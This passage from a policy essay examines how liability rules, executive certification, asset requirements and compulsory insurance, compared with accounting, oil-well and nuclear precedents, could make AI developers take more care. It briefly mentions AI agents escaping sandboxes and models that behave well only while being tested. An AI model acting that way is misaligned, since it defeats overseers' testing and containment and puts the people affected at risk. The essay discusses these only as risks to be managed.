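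|---|---|
| SEC enforcement action | About 6% |
| Class action lawsuit | 5 to 10% |
| New chief executive or chief financial officer | 15 to 26% |
| New auditor | 6 to 9% |

The comparison controlled for the size and duration of the accounting errors and the fall in share price. The pattern held even when there was evidence that someone had deliberately misstated the accounts. The researchers' explanation is that executives who had reported a weakness couldn't later say they were unaware of it.

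However, all 659 companies in the study had to correct their accounts. The sample leaves out companies that disclosed a weakness, fixed it and never published a false figure, so honesty may still be the better choice on average. Coates and Srinivasan report that of 733 companies that disclosed a serious weakness in the three years to 2006, 59 per cent had fixed it within a year, though 30 per cent were still reporting it after three years. But the study is discouraging for executives who can't be sure of fixing a problem in time, and they are the ones who most need to speak up. AI executives would often be in that position, because a developer may find a dangerous behaviour long before anyone knows how to remove it.

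### Prosecutions

The most famous prosecution for false certification failed. HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals, had exaggerated its profits by about $2.7 billion. Its founder, Richard Scrushy, was the first chief executive tried under the act. Five former chief financial officers pleaded guilty and testified against him. He said they had hidden the fraud from him, and in June 2005 a jury acquitted him on all 36 counts.

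In 2009 an Alabama judge hearing a shareholders' civil suit held Scrushy responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion. The lower standard of proof in civil cases probably explains much of the difference between this ruling and his criminal acquittal. One of his finance chiefs, Weston Smith, did plead guilty under the certification rule to certifying a false report.

Prosecutors have rarely used section 906. An executive who knowingly signs false accounts has normally committed fraud anyway, so prosecutors can usually bring ordinary fraud charges. Coates and Srinivasan found no evidence that section 302 had significantly increased officers' risk of liability. They also report that of 1,293 court decisions between 2002 and 2012 in Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, only 15 mentioned the act, and none held directors liable for breaching duties it created.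 Executives had little reason to expect prison, so if certification made accounts more honest, it was probably through the extra checking they demanded before signing.

### Certification and audits for AI companies

California nearly adopted a similar requirement for AI. Senate Bill 1047 would have made developers of the most expensive models send the state's attorney general a yearly statement of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The statement would have had to assess what harm the model could do and how likely the company's safety protocol was to fail to prevent it, and explain how the signer had checked that the company was following the protocol. An earlier version required developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, but legislators removed this in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the following month.

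SB 53, which California adopted in 2025, does not require executives to sign such a certification. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious safety incidents, and give the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from the company. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes broadly similar duties. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and the company pays penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. An executive who approves a misleading safety framework in either state therefore risks her job and reputation more than her own money.

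The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is closer to section 404. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, though the deal is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). Administration officials have since met the six companies and given them until 31 December to hire outside auditors (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The minimum standards for controls are due by 31 January 2027. Officials also set January dates for board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

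The companies will therefore choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai, whose firm sells AI assessments and would gain from strict accreditation, asks who will audit the auditors. Congress faced the same question in 2002, when accountants largely regulated themselves. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers audit firms, sets their standards, inspects their work and disciplines them. By 2014 the oversight board had more than 600 staff and a budget of $180 million, funded by fees on companies and audit firms. Congress also barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and put each company's audit committee in charge of hiring its auditor. AI auditors have no comparable supervisor. Rice and Weber's finding about fees suggests that a developer shouldn't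 be able to reward a friendly auditor with other work.

Two developers have gone further and let evaluators work inside their companies. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators also publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

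An embedded evaluator could see an internal test like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach in time to object, while an auditor who comes once a year would probably read about it afterwards. But nobody has to sign anything when an evaluator objects. A stronger arrangement would require a named executive to answer each serious objection in writing before the test goes ahead.

### What an AI executive could truthfully certify

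A chief executive can certify that accounts "fairly present" the company's finances because accountants share a set of rules. Two competent auditors who saw the salesman's email would probably agree about the $12 million. Alignment has no such rules, so a certificate that a model is aligned would mean whatever the signer wanted. Almost anyone could sign it if it included the words "to my knowledge", as section 302 does, but only a reckless person would sign it without those words if the penalty were prison.

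An executive could truthfully sign something narrower:

| Certificate | How someone could check it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| In 3,000 test runs, the agent never left its sandbox | Examine the logs and repeat the tests | Whether the agent behaves the same way outside tests |
| The company ran every test in its protocol and investigated every failure | Compare the protocol with the test records | Whether the protocol includes the right tests |
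| The company expects fewer than 10 escapes per million tasks | Count the escapes later | Whether a disaster happens before the count |

Even a perfect test record gives less assurance than it seems to. If the true chance of an escape on each run is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives *p* of about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean runs, the escape rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.1 per cent, or about 1,000 escapes in a million tasks. This estimate assumes that the tests resemble real work, which is doubtful if the model can tell when someone is testing it.

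A certificate of process has the same weakness as the negligence rule, and the company may also keep its protocol easy to follow. But the executive can know whether the certificate is true, so a court can fairly punish her if she lies. A certificate of outcome, like strict liability, avoids the negligence rule's weakness, but its truth depends partly on luck and on science that doesn't exist yet. It seems best to penalize executives personally for false statements about process and make the company pay for bad outcomes.

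I find the forecast in the last row a promising compromise. There is some precedent in banking, where lenders set money aside for loans they expect to go bad. Coates and Srinivasan cite a study which found that the amounts set aside matched actual losses more closely after a 1992 rule made banks report on their internal controls. An AI developer that forecast 10 escapes per million tasks and recorded 40 might only have been unlucky or mistaken. If it missed in the same direction every quarter, regulators would have good reason to question its tests. Forecasts would work for frequent, minor incidents, but not for a catastrophe that might happen once.

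A process certificate could also borrow section 302's requirement that the signer be told about problems. The executive would certify that engineers had a way to send her warnings, that she had read them and that she had given the serious ones to the auditor. She would also have to list the known weaknesses in the company's oversight. Today a truthful list would probably include having no reliable way to detect a model that behaves well only during tests. Every developer might have to report that weakness year after year, so the law shouldn't treat the admission itself as proof of carelessness. It should punish an executive who knowingly left the weakness out more severely than one who reported it.

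Financial reports follow a calendar, and an AI certificate should too, so that it also covers agents the company is still testing.

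## Companies that cannot pay for the harm they may cause

A company whose assets are worth less than the harm it causes is judgment-proof, meaning that it can't pay for all of the harm. In 2007 the city of Midland, Texas, alleged that a well belonging to Heritage Standard, a small oil company, had contaminated the groundwater on city-owned land. The state ordered a clean-up, and in 2010 the company filed for bankruptcy, according to Inside Climate News. A company that can expect bankruptcy to limit what it pays has less reason to prevent the damage.

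### Why limited assets lead to too little care

Shavell analysed the problem in a 1986 paper, *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Suppose a strictly liable company has assets *A*, which are smaller than the harm *H*. An accident costs society *H* but costs the company only *A*, because it then goes bankrupt. The company therefore minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*)*A*,

where *x* is again its spending on care and *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident. It stops spending when −*p*′(*x*)*A* = 1, that is, when another dollar of care would save it only a dollar. Society would want it to continue until −*p*′(*x*)*H* = 1. Each extra dollar of care prevents less than the one before, so the company with less to lose stops too early.

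In the earlier example of an accident with a loss of 100, moderate care cost 3 and cut the chance of an accident from 15 to 10 per cent. A company with assets of 50 expects to pay 8 with moderate care and 7.5 with none, so it takes none. Moderate care is worthwhile only for a company with assets above 60. A company with assets of 80 would therefore take the right amount of care even though it couldn't pay for the whole loss.

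In 1990, the economist T. Randolph Beard added the qualification that if an accident would bankrupt the company, the money it spent on care comes out of what the victims would have received. The company's expected cost is then *x* + *p*(*x*)(*A* − *x*), which makes care slightly cheaper for it. In the example, moderate care becomes worthwhile at assets of 54 instead of 60. Beard showed that a poor company might in theory even take too much care.

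van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, reply that shareholders wouldn't leave spare money in the company for victims to claim. They would pay it to themselves as dividends, so each dollar spent on care would cost them a full dollar. Young AI companies usually reinvest their money, so Beard's point may fit them better than it fits an oil shipper. But Trout notes Shavell's answer that the effect is small when accidents are unlikely. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent, care is only about 1 per cent cheaper.

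### Whether negligence works better near insolvency

Ramakrishnan supports his view that negligence gives better incentives near insolvency with an example. A developer with $5 billion in assets has a model that could cause $200 billion of harm, and it can choose one of three safety regimes. The table shows the expected costs in millions of dollars, first under strict liability and then under negligence with two possible standards of care.

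| Safety regime | Cost | Risk | Total cost to society | Company's cost, strict liability | Company's cost, $50m standard | Company's cost, $200m standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 | 50 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 | 200 | 200 |

Society would want the comprehensive regime, but strict liability leads the company to choose the basic one. If courts require the $50 million regime, the company adopts it, because that costs less than using the basic one and risking liability. The company would ignore a requirement to adopt the $200 million regime and use the basic one instead.

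These figures assume that the company knows the risks, cares only about its average cost, has no insurance and can lose at most its $5 billion. They also assume that courts hold a company liable whenever it falls short of the standard, and only then. They leave out Beard's small discount.

For a company with $5 billion in assets, negligence does better only if courts require less care than they should. A court that weighed the costs against the harm would require the comprehensive regime, since moving up from the advanced regime costs $150 million and prevents $800 million of expected harm. Courts don't normally lower the standard because a defendant is poor. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives the company a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime too, but on his own figures that incentive is far too weak. Whatever the courts decide, the basic regime never costs the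 company more than $60 million on average, so the threat of liability isn't enough to make it spend $200 million on the comprehensive one.

A richer company has more to lose, and would find the $200 million standard worth meeting once its assets exceeded $30 billion. At that point, the advanced regime would cost it $50 million plus a 0.5 per cent chance of losing everything, an expected total of $200 million. Under strict liability, it would choose the $200 million regime only if its assets exceeded $37.5 billion. It would choose the $50 million advanced regime with assets above $4 billion under a negligence standard set at $50 million, and above $8 billion under strict liability. Ramakrishnan is therefore right that negligence can work better, but only for companies within certain ranges of wealth. For a company with more than $37.5 billion, a $50 million standard would work worse than strict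 liability, because the company would stop at the advanced regime instead of choosing the $200 million one.

The advantage also depends on accurate courts. A company with $5 billion would go back to the basic regime if courts wrongly blamed it more than 40 per cent of the time when it had met the $50 million standard. When a company meets the standard, the victims of a catastrophe get nothing from it. Under strict liability they would share its $5 billion, though that is only 2.5 cents for each dollar of harm.

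In a better example from Ramakrishnan, care reduces the size of the catastrophe instead of its probability. A developer can release a model in two ways, each with a 1 per cent risk of disaster. One would cause $1 trillion of damage and the other, which is more profitable, $5 trillion. A developer with less than $1 trillion goes bankrupt in both cases, so strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might clear it of liability, so a developer with $500 billion would give up as much as $5 billion in profit to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing everything. Much of the work of containing AI agents is similar, since limits on what an agent can reach make an escape less destructive even when they don't make it less likely. Negligence helps here only if courts accept that a careful company could release the model at all.

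### Parent companies and pollution

Shareholders can normally lose only what they invested in a company. This rule, limited liability, makes it safer to invest in a business without watching its every decision. It also protects a company that owns another, so a parent company can put dangerous work into a subsidiary with few assets and lose only the subsidiary if something goes badly wrong.

The best evidence that this changes behaviour comes from American factories. Federal law lets the government make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, but courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay for an insolvent subsidiary. In some regions, a parent was liable if it controlled the subsidiary or could have. In others, it was usually liable only if it had abused the corporate form, for example to commit fraud. In 1998, the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent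 was liable only if there had been such abuse or if it had operated the polluting site itself.

Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared factories where the ruling gave parent companies new protection with factories where parent companies already had it, including factories with the same parent. Over the next five years, the newly protected group released 5 to 9 per cent more toxic waste into the ground than the other group. It also made 15 to 17 per cent fewer changes to equipment and production methods to reduce pollution. Output and employment did not noticeably change, so the extra pollution came from taking less care rather than making more goods.

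The effects were concentrated in subsidiaries with weaker finances, as Shavell's model predicts. They were also stronger where executives earned more when the parent's share price was more volatile, and the same could happen at AI companies that pay their executives largely in stock options. The factories reported their own pollution figures, but they had little reason to lie, because they could be penalized for a false report but not for a high one.

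A later court ruling, in 2008, had the opposite effect. It made it harder for companies to escape some clean-up duties through bankruptcy, which left their lenders exposed. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) found that the affected companies' borrowing costs rose and their pollution fell.

An AI developer could try the same strategy by running its riskiest agents in a subsidiary. The parent could keep ownership of the model and license it to the subsidiary, which would then have few assets for victims to collect. But the parent's engineers would probably still build the sandbox and run the tests, and a court could hold the parent liable if they were careless, much as *Bestfoods* left parents liable for sites they operated themselves. The strategy would protect the parent better if the subsidiary did this work itself, but the parent would then have less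 control over safety.

### Small companies in dangerous trades

A large company can also leave the dangerous work to a separate small one. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied hazards such as chemicals that make workers ill many years later. By the time the workers sue, a small company may have closed or may own almost nothing. Ringleb and Wiggins linked changes in liability rules to the number of small companies entering risky industries in the US between 1967 and 1980, and suggested that large companies were spinning off hazardous work.

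*Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules* (Hamilton, 1998) showed that higher liability can draw new companies into a market even when every company can pay its debts in full. If higher liability makes large-scale production especially expensive, existing companies produce less and new ones fill the gap. The arrival of new companies therefore doesn't prove that they entered because they couldn't be made to pay for harm. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know whether the newcomers could pay for the harm they caused.

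Oil shipping has more direct examples. In 1990, it became clear that a new law would effectively remove the dollar limits on liability for oil spills in US waters. A Texas trader offered to bear refiners' liability by owning their oil until it reached them, for a fee of at least 10 cents a barrel. Some shippers prepared to divide their fleets into single-ship companies. van ’t Veld and colleagues report that such companies' share of ocean-going tankers in US trade rose from 29.6 per cent in 1980 to 45.5 per cent in 1991. But most of that period came before the new law, so something else may explain much of the rise.

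Other evidence from the same industry suggests that companies don't always hand risky work to contractors when liability rises. *Liability and organizational choice* found that oil companies contracted out less after the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* spill. A contractor that is close to insolvency takes less care and may cause more accidents. If courts can still make the oil company pay for some of those accidents, hiring the contractor may cost it more than doing the work itself.

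Some small oil producers in Texas have little to lose if they are held liable for harm. Producers are supposed to plug a well with cement when it stops producing, to keep oil and gas out of the groundwater. Plugging typically costs $22,000 to $180,000 (Ford School of Public Policy, *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks*, 2026). In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), Boomhower studied more than 8,000 producers and found that a fifth had revenue of less than about $27,000 a year. Plugging a single well could cost such a company more than its revenue for the year.

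Before Texas made every producer post a bond, companies leaving the industry abandoned about 16 unplugged wells a month. Among the smallest 80 per cent of companies, Boomhower counted about nine abandoned wells for every 100 leases they had operated, compared with one to three among the largest fifth. Small companies tend to own old wells that produce little, which could account for some of the difference. But according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), the number of abandoned wells fell sharply once bonds were compulsory. Small drillers' violations of water-protection rules also fell sharply, while large drillers' violations barely changed. This suggests that many small producers had been counting on bankruptcy to avoid paying for the harm they caused.

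Large companies can still pass their old wells to small ones. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-revenue wells were especially likely to go to low-revenue companies. According to the Ford School's summary, which covers four states between 1992 and 2023, recently transferred wells were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged. The sellers may have wanted to avoid the cost of plugging the wells, or the buyers may have been able to run them more cheaply.

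### What AI developers could pay

In mid-2025 Trout asked whether a $20 billion liability would bankrupt the leading AI developers. He thought it extremely unlikely for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which each had hundreds of billions of dollars in net assets, but quite possible for many start-ups. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion and Anthropic at about $60 billion, but both were losing money, and either might have had to ask investors for more money just after a disaster.

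OpenAI and Anthropic have both grown enormously since Trout wrote. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, put their combined revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026. When Trout was writing, Anthropic's was about $2 billion, and OpenAI expected $13 billion for 2025. A $20 billion claim is therefore much less likely to bankrupt either company now. But revenue is a poor measure of what victims could collect, because developers spend much of it on computing and, in a bankruptcy, secured lenders are paid before people the company has injured.

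A company's incentives depend on what its owners stand to lose, which is closer to its market value than to its cash. At its 2025 value of $60 billion, Anthropic could not have paid for a $200 billion catastrophe, but it was well above the $37.5 billion at which strict liability leads to the comprehensive regime in Ramakrishnan's example. A large developer can therefore have enough reason to take the precautions society wants even if it could not pay in full for the harm it might cause.

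Larger catastrophes are more worrying because they justify more expensive precautions. Suppose the harm could reach $5 trillion, and a company that has cut the risk to 0.1 per cent could halve it by spending another $2 billion. Society would benefit, because this would prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm. But a company worth $500 billion would reduce its own expected losses by only $250 million. Its owners would need more than $4 trillion at stake for the precaution to pay for itself, and nearly every developer is judgment-proof for harms on this scale.

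Trout concluded that being judgment-proof was not the industry's main problem. He doubted that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion. He thought the race for market share and the founders' overconfidence mattered more. He may be right about the founders, but he chose $20 billion because it was about the most that insurers could cover. A catastrophe could cost far more, so his conclusion is less convincing for the accidents people fear most than for those of around $20 billion.

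Much of an AI company's value can also leave with its employees. Trout points out that its main assets are often its staff and what they know, and California, where many of them work, doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. If a disaster bankrupted a developer, its shareholders would lose their investment, but its researchers could be working for a rival the next month. The founders could too, so they have less to lose than the company's market value suggests.

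Character.AI came close to this, because its founders had already left for Google when Megan Garcia sued. Nobody has shown that they left to avoid lawsuits. She also sued Google, which could certainly pay. Buyers in a bankruptcy sale usually take the assets free of most earlier claims, so someone who discovers an injury only now may have to claim against whatever the bankruptcy leaves of Character.AI.

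### Start-ups that deploy agents

Many companies that deploy AI agents have much less money than the developers. Suppose a start-up with $2 million runs an agent that has a 4 per cent chance of causing $50 million of damage in a year, perhaps by deleting a client's records. Paying people to check the agent's work would cost $500,000 and cut the risk to 1 per cent. The checking would prevent $1.5 million of expected harm, but it would save the start-up only $60,000, because the start-up can't pay more than the $2 million it has. So it doesn't do the checking.

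As AI agents become more capable, a small company can cause more harm without necessarily having more money to pay for it. Ten employees running thousands of agents can do far more damage in a day than they could on their own. A large client may refuse to hire a start-up that couldn't pay for a mistake, which gives the start-up some reason to be careful. But strangers whose computers its agents break into can't apply that pressure, because they never chose to deal with the start-up.

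### Models that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can run the model on their own machines. The developer can't monitor how people use their copies or withdraw them, and victims of misuse often can't collect from the people responsible. A developer that gives the model away also earns no fees from it to help pay claims.

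A company as rich as Meta can publish a model and still have plenty to lose in court. A small laboratory may be judgment-proof because it has almost no assets, and a large foreign developer may be effectively judgment-proof because it keeps its assets where the victims' courts can't reach them. If the law made publication risky only for companies that can be made to pay, open models might increasingly come from those that can't, just as low-value oil wells tend to end up with the poorest producers.

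A model can remain dangerous after its developer goes bankrupt. The developer can shut down a model that runs only on its own servers, but copies of an open model keep working, and there may be nobody left to release a fix or warn users.

### Expecting the government to pay

A company also has less to lose if it expects the government to rescue it, an effect economists call charity hazard. If its owners expect a rescue with probability *g*, they behave as if they had only (1 − *g*)*A* at stake. In Ramakrishnan's example, a strictly liable company with $40 billion would choose the comprehensive regime. If its owners thought there was a 10 per cent chance of a full rescue, they would act as if they had $36 billion at stake and choose the advanced regime instead.

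Governments may find it hard to let a leading AI developer fail if hospitals, banks and the armed forces depend on its models. But they could keep the models running without rescuing the shareholders, for example by selling the business to a competitor, and they could compensate victims directly. Neither policy would weaken the owners' reasons to be careful, so long as the owners still lost their investment. The government would have to make clear in advance that they would lose it, and developers would have to believe this. Developers might not, because officials in a crisis may decide that keeping the existing company and its managers is the quickest way to keep the models running.

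## Compulsory insurance, asset requirements and shared liability

The law can require a company to insure against disasters it could not afford to pay for. The company then pays a premium in advance, whether or not anything goes wrong. If the premium falls when the company takes more care, the company has a reason to prevent even an accident that would bankrupt it.

### How a premium can stand in for missing assets

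In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion in assets and a model that could cause $200 billion of harm chose the $10 million safety regime under strict liability. If the law also required it to carry $20 billion of cover, and the insurer charged exactly what it expected to pay out, the premium would depend on the regime. It would be $200 million under the $10 million regime, which carries a 1 per cent risk of disaster, and $100 million under the $50 million regime, which carries a 0.5 per cent risk. The developer would choose the safer regime because it would cost $40 million more but save $100 million in premiums.

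In effect, the developer now has $25 billion at stake, its own $5 billion plus the $20 billion on which it pays premiums. The table shows its total expected cost in millions of dollars.

| Safety regime | Uninsured | With $2bn of cover | With $20bn of cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 140 | 500 |
| Basic ($10m) | 60 | 80 | 260 |
| Advanced ($50m) | 75 | 85 | 175 |
| Comprehensive ($200m) | 205 | 207 | 225 |

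Even with $20 billion of cover, the developer doesn't choose the comprehensive regime, because it would cost another $150 million and save only $100 million. The developer would need more than $32.5 billion of cover to choose it, and Trout estimates that the most any company can buy is about $20 billion. The developer wouldn't buy the $20 billion voluntarily, because that would raise its costs from $60 million to $175 million, and it gains little by insuring a debt that bankruptcy would cancel anyway.

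The upgrade also depends on the insurer being able to tell the advanced regime from the basic one. If it can't, it has to charge the same for both, and the developer pays the premium and stays with the basic regime. The insurer must also be willing to charge careless customers more and to refuse the worst of them. When insurance is compulsory, a company that is refused cover can't operate, which gives the insurer some of the power of a regulator.

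Insurance can also make a company less careful. Suppose the possible accident would cost only $4 billion, which the developer could pay itself. Without insurance, it would choose the basic regime. With full cover at a fixed premium, it gains nothing by preventing an accident, so it spends nothing on safety. A deductible, the part of each loss that the customer still pays, reduces this moral hazard. In this example, the deductible would have to exceed $1 billion for the developer to choose the basic regime again.

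Insurers can also inspect their customers, require particular precautions and refuse claims that follow gross negligence. Trout cites a study of American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and became 30 per cent safer when monitored. In his reading of studies on pollution, insurance sometimes increased small, frequent leaks but reduced catastrophic ones such as oil spills.

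The law could instead require the developer to hold $25 billion of its own. The developer would then be risking its own money, so it would choose the same regime as with $20 billion of fairly priced insurance, and no insurer would have to judge its safety work. But few start-ups could raise that much, while a careful one might afford a premium. Economic theory doesn't clearly favour either rule. Trout reports that asset requirements may work better when a company mostly controls how likely an accident is, and insurance when it mostly controls how bad the accident would be.

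### What happened when Texas required bonds

The best evidence that such a rule can work comes from the small Texas oil producers that used to abandon their wells. In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every producer to post a bond, which guaranteed money for cleanup if the producer didn't do it. The requirement took effect for each company when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months and companies couldn't change them, so Boomhower could compare companies that already needed a bond with similar ones that didn't yet.

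Many small producers left the industry. Among companies that had been producing since before 1997, about 15 per cent left in the year the rule took effect, up from 9 per cent the year before. In the smallest fifth, 28 per cent left, while the rate in the largest fifth stayed at 7 per cent. The smallest 80 per cent of companies also cut their output by about 5 per cent when they became bonded.

The number of wells that departing companies abandoned fell from about 16 a month to 3. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrolled from a well, fell by 69 per cent relative to the number of active drilling rigs, or by 51 per cent when Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison. The blowout result is less certain because Boomhower measures the change from when the law passed, nine months before anyone needed a bond, and because the records don't reliably identify the company responsible.

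Part of the improvement came from bad operators leaving the market rather than reforming. The American Economic Association explains that insurers based premiums on a driller's safety record and ability to pay for damage, and that the drillers with the worst records left. Most of their production went to larger companies with better records, so Texas's oil production fell little. Among the smallest 60 per cent of companies, about 13 per cent of the most valuable leases changed hands that year, compared with 4 per cent in the surrounding years.

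A similar rule for AI agents might push out the start-ups that take the biggest risks with other people's computers, and their customers could go to safer suppliers. The rule would also leave fewer companies in the market. AI agents would be much harder to insure than wells in Texas were. Every well eventually needs plugging, at a cost engineers can estimate, but nobody knows how likely an AI agent is to cause a disaster or how much that disaster would cost.

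Even where the cost is known, governments often require bonds too small to cover it. Ho, in *Managing Environmental Liability*, found that 11 of 13 states required bonds for oil and gas wells that would not cover the average cost of plugging an abandoned well. Companies can also transfer the liability, as large oil producers can by selling old wells to small producers. An AI rule would therefore have to cover whoever runs the agents, including any company that buys or licenses them.

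*Too Liable To Regulate* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) describes regulators who are lenient with coal and gas companies because enforcing the clean-up rules might push the companies into liquidation and leave the state responsible for the damage. A government could face the same problem if it waited until hospitals depended on an AI developer before requiring the developer to carry adequate insurance.

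### What insurers now sell to AI companies

Most insurance that currently covers AI is what insurers call silent cover, meaning that the policies neither mention AI nor exclude it. If a company's agent gives a client bad information or puts a bug in the client's code, the company may be able to claim on its professional liability policy. If an agent controls a machine that injures someone, general liability insurance may pay. A few cyber policies might pay if an agent opens a security hole. Trout reports that brokers expected silent cover to pay for most of the small AI losses seen by late 2025.

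Silent cover does nothing to make companies careful. If the insurer never asks about agents, a business that lets hundreds of them run unchecked pays the same premium as a competitor that reviews their work. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) found that nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

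Some insurers are excluding AI from ordinary policies. In late 2025 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, was preparing exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. An exclusion makes a wealthy business more careful, because it must pay for its AI agents' mistakes itself. But if a start-up with no money loses its cover, it has little more reason to be careful than before, and its victims lose their best chance of compensation.

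Others sell policies written specifically for AI. They include start-ups such as Armilla, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and the established insurers Chubb and Munich Re. When Trout surveyed these products in 2025, they covered only small and medium losses, mostly to customers. Trout and colleagues call the new policies early and inconsistent, but think businesses could buy billions of dollars of explicit AI cover by 2030 if insurers shared data on incidents and agreed on standards.

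Catastrophes are mostly uninsured. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and limits on each claim also rule out very large payments. Insurers have good reason to be nervous because three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments, so a fault in one model could produce thousands of claims on the same day. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by the failure of a model's supplier until they can estimate this risk.

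They also think insurers can't wait for enough accidents to calculate premiums in the usual way, because the length of tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. They want insurers to test agents and base premiums on the results. This could work for routine mistakes, but it is much less reliable for a model that behaves well only during tests, because its owner would get an undeserved discount.

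### Lessons from cyber insurance

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw a pessimistic lesson from cyber insurance, an earlier attempt to price a fast-changing digital risk. By Trout's account, they found that cyber insurers struggled to judge how secure each customer was and relied heavily on things that were easy to check, such as the customer's size and industry. They expect AI insurers to have the same difficulty. A developer whose premium was based on its revenue could halve its risk of disaster without lowering its premium.

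They also found that insurers sometimes reduced their customers' legal liability without reducing the harm, for example by hiring lawyers who kept damaging findings out of court. An insurer pays less if its customer has fewer accidents or if victims can't prove their claims, so it will tend to pay for good lawyers when they cost less than good security. Trout agrees that this is the worst way for insurance to fail, and thinks strict liability would help because it leaves less to argue about.

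Trout is more optimistic about the rest. Cyber insurers now often refuse to cover a company unless its staff need a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, to log in. An insurer can demand such a precaution without knowing exactly how much it reduces the risk. A crude premium can also reduce activity, even if it doesn't make developers more careful. A developer charged a premium for every thousand agents it ran would probably run fewer of them.

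He also points out that cyber insurers have set their overall prices well. In 2017 they paid out only 32.4 per cent of premiums in claims, despite two worldwide attacks, one of which cost insurers about $3 billion. This is evidence that cyber insurance is profitable, but not that it makes companies more secure. Insurers kept their losses down partly by excluding catastrophes, which a compulsory AI policy would most need to cover.

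### How American nuclear plants are insured

Nuclear power is the most encouraging precedent for insuring catastrophes. In the 1950s American utilities didn't want to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers didn't want to provide it. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, which channelled liability for an accident to the plant's operator, required the operator to buy insurance and promised government money above that amount. The cover now has these layers:

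1. The operator of a large plant buys about $500 million of cover from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies.
2. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the other large reactors help to pay, up to roughly $160 million for each reactor. This brings the total to about $16 billion. Congress added this layer in 1975, and the operators pay only after an accident.
3. The act limits the industry's liability to that total. Congress would decide how to compensate victims for anything more.

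The pool employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those it considers riskier. Trout reports that the pool's ratings broadly match the government regulator's. According to a 1981 study, premiums then implied one serious accident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while the leading government estimate was one in every 20,000 years. Later evidence supported the insurers, but they may have been partly lucky. Premiums include profit and a margin for the unknown, so they imply more frequent accidents than the insurer expects.

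The insurance didn't prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. The public and the government then turned against the whole industry, and operators realised that one careless company could ruin them all. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades plants. They also set up Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by its customers. An operator has to belong to the institute to buy the mutual's insurance, and the institute's inspections affect the premium. The institute once forced out an operator's chief executive by passing damaging information to the government regulator.

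Trout considers this an unusually successful case of an industry regulating itself, and credits more of the improvement to the mutual than to the older insurance pool. The effects of both are hard to separate from everything else that changed after 1979. Operators had just seen a disaster, the public was angry, and the regulator could take away operators' licences. Insurance probably helped, but nobody has measured by how much.

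### The race between developers and Trout's mandate

Trout wants AI developers to build something like the nuclear mutual before they have a disaster. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, though it didn't fund the article. He attributes low spending on safety to the race for market share and to how easily developers can copy one another's research.

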